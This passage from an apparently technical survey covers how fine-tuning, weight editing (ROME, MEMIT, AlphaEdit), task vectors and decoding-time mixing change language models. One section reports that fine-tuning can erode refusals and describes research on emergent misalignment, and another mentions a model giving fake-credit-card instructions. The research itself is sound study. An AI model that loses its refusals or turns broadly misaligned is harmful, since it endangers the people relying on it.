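To test whether attention was the cause, they used PASTA's method to increase attention to the user's text in selected heads. The first row shows the share of keywords from the hidden sentence that the model recalled. QuAC has questions about a passage, and DROP's questions also require counting, sorting or adding up facts from the passage.

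| Test | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Llama-2-13B, before | Llama-2-13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | 0.9917 | 0.9935 | 0.9207 | 0.9375 |
| QuAC | 22.20 | 22.20 | 18.60 | 19.00 |
| DROP | 44.22 | 44.16 | 46.20 | 45.84 |

Reweighting recovered about a third of the retrieval loss in the smaller model and just under half in the larger. DROP scores fell by 0.06 and 0.36 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that forcing attention towards the user can impair other abilities, but such small declines in only two models are weak evidence of harm.

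Their own remedy adds a special token, during training, to the instructions that depend heavily on the user's text. Users can later add the same token to their requests. This improved reading comprehension on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It raised Llama-2-7B's recall of the hidden sentence from 0.34 to 0.70 after training on one dataset, but lowered the model's general chat rating from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10. Chat ratings fell in three of the nine combinations and rose in the other six.

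### A narrower range of answers

Preference training does little to keep a model's answers varied. Suppose the base model writes "cold" with a probability of 0.3 and "chilled" with 0.1, and both words receive a reward of 1 while everything else receives 0. A model that always writes "cold" gets the same reward as one that keeps the two words in their original proportion. Only the KL penalty favours variety, because the divergence from the base model is 1.20 for the model that always writes "cold" and 0.92 for the one that keeps both words. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties differ by only 0.014, so a slightly higher reward for one word can outweigh the difference.

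SFT can also narrow the range of a model's answers. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code left Llama-2-7B with a limited set of solutions to each programming problem, while LoRA kept a wider range, closer to the base model's. Full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA at rank 256 with fewer than 64 attempts per problem, and the same with more. Lost variety therefore matters most to someone who generates many answers and picks the best.

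### Weaker refusals and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can happen even when the person training the model doesn't intend it. Harmless data can have this effect because it often contains no refusals, so every example trains the model to comply. Wang and colleagues removed refusals from two of their datasets to keep the models from refusing too often. Because of this risk, Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their older tasks, but the drops in their table average these tests with the other tasks, so they don't show how much safety was lost. The precautions against other forgetting also apply here, with refusals included in the tests.

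Another problem is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves badly on unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this in 2025 with models trained to write insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), later studies reproduced the effect in models of different families and sizes, and even with rank-1 LoRA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers.

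When a fine-tuned model gives a bad answer, the cause may be emergent misalignment, behaviour already present in the base model, or a loss of ability during training. To help separate these causes, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes a benchmark that measures the change from the base model on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one and reports refusals, coherence and ability separately.

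Researchers still dispute why such narrow data has such broad effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before the narrow training predicted which test questions would later get misaligned answers. The training also shifted activations in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test prompts. Both results suggest that the outcome depends partly on how the base model already represents the questions. Changing the training schedule didn't help much, and the researchers found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

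*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. Training on a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, mostly because the two sets of responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again over repeated cycles. The effect is therefore easy to reproduce, but its size in any one experiment may depend on incidental properties of the data. Brief training on good examples is not a dependable fix, because later training can undo it.

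## Editing the weights directly

Fine-tuning is a slow and imprecise way to correct one outdated fact, such as the city a restaurant is in. Direct editing calculates a change to the weights instead of reaching it through many small training steps. Locate-and-edit methods look for the part of the network that recalls a fact and rewrite it with a formula. Task vectors make larger edits by adding or subtracting the whole weight change from an earlier fine-tuning run.

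### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the program saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
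3. In the restoration run, the program adds the same noise but copies one saved activation back in, at one token and one layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the copied activation carries information that the model needs for the answer. The size of the recovery is the activation's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

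On 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the feed-forward networks' outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

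### The feed-forward network as a lookup table

A feed-forward network expands the residual stream vector and then shrinks it with a second matrix, $W$. In the reading that Meng and colleagues adopt, the expanded vector $k$ is a key that identifies the subject, and the product $Wk$ is the value stored under it. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes $W$ so that the subject's key returns a new value:

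1. The program runs the model on the subject's name, preceded by various short random texts, and averages the resulting keys. This gives $k_*$.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output. A KL penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
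3. It changes the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, the edited matrix least changes the values it returns for the sampled keys, in squared error. The change is one column vector times one row vector, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA update.

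To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one. The table shows percentages for GPT-2 XL after a single edit.

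| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed many neighbouring facts, and limited fine-tuning made the edit depend on the exact wording. ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers found its text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but less fluent.

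### An edit in two dimensions

A very small example shows why an edit affects other inputs. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and $C$ is also the identity. The edit should make the key $(1,0)$ return $(1,1)$. The missing part of the value is $(1,1) - (1,0) = (0,1)$, so the formula gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

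The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$, because it is at right angles to the edited key. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ used to return $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now returns $(0.6, 1.4)$. It receives 60% of the change because its overlap with the edited key is 0.6. For any other key $k'$, the change is

$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Suppose $(1,0)$ is the model's key for a restaurant that has moved to Paris, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the key for its sister restaurant in Lyon. The edit also shifts the model's location for the sister restaurant towards Paris. The amount of this spill-over depends on how similar the two keys are, whether or not the facts are related.

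### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time and forces an exact match. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts and $R$ holds the missing parts of their values, the change to a layer is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

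$C_0$ represents the keys the layer already stores, multiplied by a constant that sets how much they count. The formula balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, so it doesn't force either to zero. In the small example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the edited key returns $(1, 0.5)$, so its output changes by only half the intended amount. Spill-over also halves, so $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $(0.6, 1.1)$.

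MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which keeps the change to each one small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required shift in the residual stream, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the keys after editing each layer, because every edit alters the input to later layers.

The table gives results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The fluency score measures the variety of word sequences and drops when text becomes repetitive.

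| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT, all facts together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

Efficacy compares only two answers, so ROME's scores near 50% are no better than chance. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but ruined the model's writing. MEMIT did well on every measure, though specificity still fell by about ten points. It took 7.44 hours, compared with about 29 minutes for fine-tuning.

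### Protecting what the model already knows

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, allows only changes that leave a chosen set of old keys alone. The program collects the keys of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and finds the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix $P$ projects any change onto those directions, so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ and therefore

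$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The full update resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula is also meant to preserve. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

Suppose the edit in the restaurant example has to protect $(0.6, 0.8)$. The only direction at right angles to it is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Without the penalty on large changes, the bottom row of the edited matrix becomes $(1, 0.25)$. The table compares the three methods.

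| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit, protecting $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, edited | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.6, 1.4)$ | $(0.6, 1.1)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 0.25)$ |

AlphaEdit makes the full edit without changing the output for the protected key, but it now damages the output for the unprotected key $(0, 1)$. Protecting both keys would make the edit impossible, because no direction would be left free. Real keys have thousands of entries, so there are far more free directions, but still a limited number.

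Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in successive batches. Efficacy was 98.90% with AlphaEdit and 65.65% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model, since MEMIT already scored 98.55% on GPT-J. Specificity on Llama 3 fell from 89.48% to 67.88% despite AlphaEdit's guarantee. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because the program treats directions these keys barely use as unused.

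### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because causal tracing found strong effects near that layer on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing also works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

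Tracing results barely predicted how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at $-0.13$, and it was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

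Meng and colleagues partly anticipated this result in the original ROME study, where they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. Their evidence for tracing was that edits generalised best, on average, in the region it had identified. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped show that feed-forward networks and the subject's last token are important. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing is therefore useful for studying how a model recalls facts, but a poor guide to which layer to edit for a particular fact. Wang and Veitch later reached a similar conclusion about attention heads.

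### Facts that should change too

When an edit changes one fact, some related facts should change too. If a model now places the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the implied changes. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, and none that takes more than two steps of reasoning.

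The two-dimensional example suggests why. If $(0,1)$ stood for a question whose answer depends on the restaurant's location, the edit would still leave that answer unchanged, because the keys don't overlap. Meng and colleagues noted a simple case in which ROME stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limitation.

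An edited model may also invent details when it writes about topics related to the inserted fact. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's profession to medical researcher in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he often worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine.

Later work also links ripple effects to the model's internal representations. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates success on implied facts to how similar the gradients, or the weight changes each fact would require, are for the original and related facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between representations, which may not match the connections a person would see. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026)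 proposes optimising an edit together with its neighbouring facts as a remedy.

### Collapse after many edits

Facts change continually, so a deployed model would need new edits every week, and each edit can damage earlier ones. Suppose the engineer in the small example notices that $(0.6, 0.8)$ now returns $(0.6, 1.4)$ and uses ROME again to restore $(0.6, 0.8)$. The bottom row of the matrix changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.64, 0.52)$. This edit works, but it undoes more than a third of the first one, because $(1, 0)$ now returns $(1, 0.64)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

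*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured this effect on GPT-J. As edits accumulated, the model's recall of facts about neighbouring subjects steadily worsened under both ROME and MEMIT. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, possibly because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

AlphaEdit tries to prevent such damage but succeeds only up to a point. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its efficacy at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact in percent.

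| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan don't rule out a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general abilities. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Editing only facts can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. After about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B did much worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound alarming.

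AlphaEdit's results also varied across newer models. It reached 99.80% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.25% on Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because Gemma normalises the feed-forward network's output before adding it to the residual stream. It failed on Phi-3 as well, but Phi-3 had scored close to 50% before any editing, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, argue that collapse is avoidable and comes from how existing methods combine successive edits. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits, but calculating all edits together still worked at 10,000. In the small example, solving for both keys at once gives a bottom row of $(1, 0.25)$, which satisfies both edits.

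Their method updates the weights one edit at a time but reaches the same result as recalculating everything together. After simplification, the rule for a new key $k$ and value $v$ is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v - W_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1 kk^\top$$

$A_j$ combines the keys of the old knowledge with those of all edits so far, and $\lambda_1$ sets the importance of new facts. The program stores only this running matrix, not every earlier fact. The two procedures are mathematically identical, although rounding errors can build up over many steps.

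Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods that account for them, such as AlphaEdit. For their own method, it doesn't grow with the number of edits. Methods whose limits grow faster also fail sooner, though an upper limit can't prove that a model will collapse. Suresh and Hariharan, who edited 100 facts at a time, found that AlphaEdit failed later than it did in Liu and colleagues' study. They note that batch size may affect when the damage begins.

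### What happens when the model writes freely

Most of these scores compare the probabilities of two answers or test the model under favourable conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models could answer ordinary questions. They built a benchmark, QAEdit, from three sets of questions and edited the model to correct answers it had got wrong. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7B, whereas earlier evaluations had typically reported about 96%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, but GRACE, which adds a separate memory to the model, scored 1.2%.

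A major cause was teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". With teacher forcing, the program supplies "Horacio" before testing the next token, even if the model would have written another name. The usual evaluation also stops at the length of the right answer, so it misses anything the model adds. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then repeated his name over and over.

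Yang and colleagues tested each condition on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. Figures are percentages.

| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions added to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| AI judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
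| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change caused the largest drop for all three methods. Some of these edits had therefore inserted the right answer, but the model didn't stop after giving it.

Results were much worse after 1,000 successive edits. Limited fine-tuning answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average across three models, but it badly damaged unrelated knowledge. The other methods averaged about 3%, with ROME and MEMIT close to zero. When MEMIT inserted all 1,000 facts at once, Llama 3 8B still answered fewer than 30% correctly. Making sequential edits equivalent to batch edits, as Liu and colleagues do, would therefore not be enough for this kind of use.

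Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, but Suresh and Hariharan found a similar problem with it. AlphaEdit's probability scores matched the published ones, yet the edited models wrote incoherent text. The code that generated the text caused part of the problem. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited model but not the edited one, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the software or the edits caused the remaining fault.

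### Adding and subtracting whole tasks

Locate-and-edit methods need a fact with a clear subject. Task vectors can change broader skills and habits. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_0$$

A LoRA update is the task vector of the matrix it belongs to. An engineer can add several vectors to the original weights, each with its own control strength $\lambda_i$, or subtract one:

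$$\theta_{\text{multi-task}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i, \qquad \theta_{\text{negated}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau$$

To make a model less toxic, for instance, an engineer fine-tunes a copy on toxic text and subtracts the resulting vector from the original. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* found that this reduced toxic output while preserving performance on other tasks. Adding vectors from several specialised models produced one model that did well on all their tasks, and sometimes better on a single task than before. The arithmetic needs no further training and leaves the model the same size. Later studies, listed in *Task Vector Bases* (2025), used subtraction to reduce false statements, social bias and hallucination. Subtraction also serves as a method of unlearning.

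Vectors can also form analogies. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the formula $\tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C)$ for a task that relates to A as B relates to C. For example, a restaurant with English menus and reviews in both English and French could try to build a vector for French menus by subtracting its English-review vector from its French-review vector and adding the result to its English-menu vector.

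Addition works best when the vectors change the model in unrelated directions. Suppose a model has two weights, $(2, 1)$, and fine-tuning on menus changes them to $(3, 1)$, a task vector of $(1, 0)$. If the vector for wine lists is $(0, 1)$, adding both gives $(3, 2)$, which keeps both changes. If the wine-list vector is instead $(-1, 1)$, the sum is $(2, 2)$, and the change for menus is lost. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies nearly perpendicular task vectors as the critical assumption behind addition. Addition may fail even when the vectors are perpendicular, because the network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so combined changes can have effects that neither has alone.

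*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested how much this nonlinearity matters in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It replaced each model with a linear approximation around the original weights, in which the effects of weight changes add up. Subtracting vectors worked better in the approximated models. When several vectors were added, these models also kept more of their single-task accuracy, but their absolute accuracy was lower. The nonlinear parts of the network thus seem to improve performance on the tasks but also make the tasks interfere more with each other.

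Another approach is to change the fine-tuning that produces the vectors. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) trains only a small part of the weights for each task, which leaves fewer weights where two vectors can conflict. It tests subtraction by lowering accuracy on the unwanted task as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of the performance on a control task. This condition matters because a task vector, like a steering vector, also captures incidental features of the examples, such as their length.

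## When a change at one level equals a change at another

Adding the difference between two models' logits can have much the same effect as adding a task vector, without changing any weights. Several changes at one level have a counterpart like this at another. For example, scaling a cached value has nearly the same effect as reweighting attention. A few of these equivalences are exact, but most hold only under conditions that real models don't fully meet.

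### The ideal result of reward training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model $\pi_0$. If a model could represent any distribution over whole answers, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this in place of the reward makes the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel, and the objective becomes

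$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other model scores as high.

Suppose a customer asks whether a soup contains nuts. The base model gives a wrong answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.8 and the right answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.2. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. The formula multiplies the right answer's probability by $e^2 = 7.389$, which gives 1.478, and leaves the wrong answer's at 0.8. These sum to $Z = 2.278$, and dividing by $Z$ gives new probabilities of 0.65 for the right answer and 0.35 for the wrong one. The new model scores 0.41, compared with 0.20 for the base model.

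A smaller $\beta$ moves more probability to the right answer. *Beyond the Last Loop* shows that when every reward is 0 or 1, the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero is the base model's distribution over the rewarded answers. Rejection sampling produces the same distribution, and so would a perfect repair to constrained decoding.

### What decoding would have to know

The formula doesn't mention weights, so a program could in principle draw from $\pi^*$ without any training. To do so one token at a time, it would need

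$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \pi_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid x_{\le t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid x_{<t}\right]}$$

as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves. Each expectation is an average over all the ways the base model might finish the text. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) expresses the same quantity as a value function, $V = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which depends on the values of all possible next tokens, and so on to the end of the text. Calculating it exactly is as infeasible as calculating the chance of a valid ending in constrained decoding. Reward-guided decoding therefore relies on estimates.

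Even with a perfect estimate of the average reward, guidance would give a different result from ideal training. Suppose two openings, A and B, are equally likely under the base model. Every answer that starts with A earns 0.5. Half of those that start with B earn 1, and the other half earn 0. The average reward is 0.5 for both, so guidance by average reward leaves each opening at 50%. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 2.718 after A and 4.195 after B, so the ideal trained model picks B 61% of the time.

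*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the average reward. Its rule is optimal for a different objective, which penalises only the divergence at the next token. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) derives the formula for whole answers but applies it token by token, which is also an approximation.

### Changing the KL penalty after training

Finding a good $\beta$ usually means training a separate model for each candidate value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that one trained model contains enough information to calculate the others. The ratio of its probabilities to the base model's reveals the reward up to a constant. Raising this ratio to a power $\lambda$ gives the ideal model for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$:

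$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

In the nut example, $\lambda = 2$ changes 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.07 and 0.93, exactly what training with $\beta = 0.25$ would ideally produce. In practice, the program mixes the logits of the two models at each token:

$$z' = \lambda\, z_{\text{trained}} + (1 - \lambda)\, z_{\text{base}}$$

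A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the trained one, while higher values exaggerate the effect of training. Mixing token by token is no longer exact. For example, with openings A and B, $\lambda = 2$ gives A a probability of 30%, while the true optimum for $\beta = 0.25$ gives it 21%.

To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older model, to summarise Reddit posts with $\beta = 0.1$, then used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also retrained the model at these values and used PaLM 2, a large Google model, to compare summaries for 1,000 posts. Mixed and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even when $\lambda$ was well above 1, and both did better with a penalty below 0.1.

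Setting $\lambda$ too high damages the text. When someone asked Zephyr-7B, a chat model, how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and a warning at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$ it still warned the user but began running words together. In another test, a PaLM 2 model had to turn lists of arguments into prose without inventing content. It invented less at $\lambda = 2$ than at very low values, but at $\lambda = 5$ it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

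Running two models doubles the time and memory required for generation. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to find a promising $\beta$ and then retraining only at that value. Mixing the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids this overhead but gave worse results. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) tries to build the same adjustable control into a single model.

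### Borrowing a change from a smaller model

Realignment requires a trained version of the model. Proxy tuning, from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, works when only a smaller model has been through training. It adds the small model's change in logits to those of the large base model:

$$z' = z_{\text{large}} + \left(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, base}}\right)$$

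Proxy tuning is the DExperts formula with a control strength of 1. A tuned model's logits always equal its base model's logits plus the change that tuning made. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that proxy tuning replaces this change, which is unknown for the large model, with the known change from a small model.

The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models as the small pair. All figures are percentages.

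| Test | Small chat model | Large base model | Proxy-tuned | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

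Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the base and chat models on average, and 91.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Results varied widely between tests. The 70-billion-parameter model closed only about half the gap on mathematics but outperformed the chat model on the last test.

The theory of reward training suggests one reason for the weak mathematics score. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, at the optimum, the change in a token's log-probability is its advantage divided by $\beta$, where the advantage is the amount by which the token raises the value of the text. In proxy tuning, the advantages reflect the small model's ability to finish an answer, so they may undervalue a difficult first step in a calculation that only the large model can complete.

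The method also did poorly on code. A 13-billion-parameter model proxy-tuned with a small Python specialist solved 65.7% of one set of problems, given ten attempts at each, while the specialist alone solved 68.9%. The proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7%, far below the 89.2% of a directly tuned model of the same size. General training at a larger scale apparently adds little once the small model has specialised.

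Formats carried over much better. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics solutions that put four hash signs before the final answer. The proxy-tuned large models used this marker in over 99.7% of their answers, although only the small model had been trained to use it. A change in logits can therefore make a very unlikely token the most likely one.

Proxy tuning can work through a restricted interface. GPT-3.5's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about recent news, where it raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. They had trained the small model on articles retrieved for these questions, so the gain is probably larger than an ordinary update would bring. The original method requires the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids this by combining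 predictions for bytes instead of tokens, and its proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 beat both the large base model and the small tuned one.

### Steering vectors and LoRA in one formula

Inside the network, some matches are exact. Because a steering vector added at every token amounts to a change of bias, an engineer could store it in the model's parameters and get the same output. Xu and colleagues use one formula for this change and for weight updates:

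$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are control strengths. Subtracting the original output gives the shift in the activations, $\Delta h = m_1 \Delta W h_i + m_2 \Delta b$. The table compares three forms for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, with LoRA at rank 8.

| Form | Shift in the activations | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| Local weight update | $m(\Delta W h_i + \Delta b)$ | 16,781,312 |
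| LoRA | $m\,BA\,h_i$ | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |

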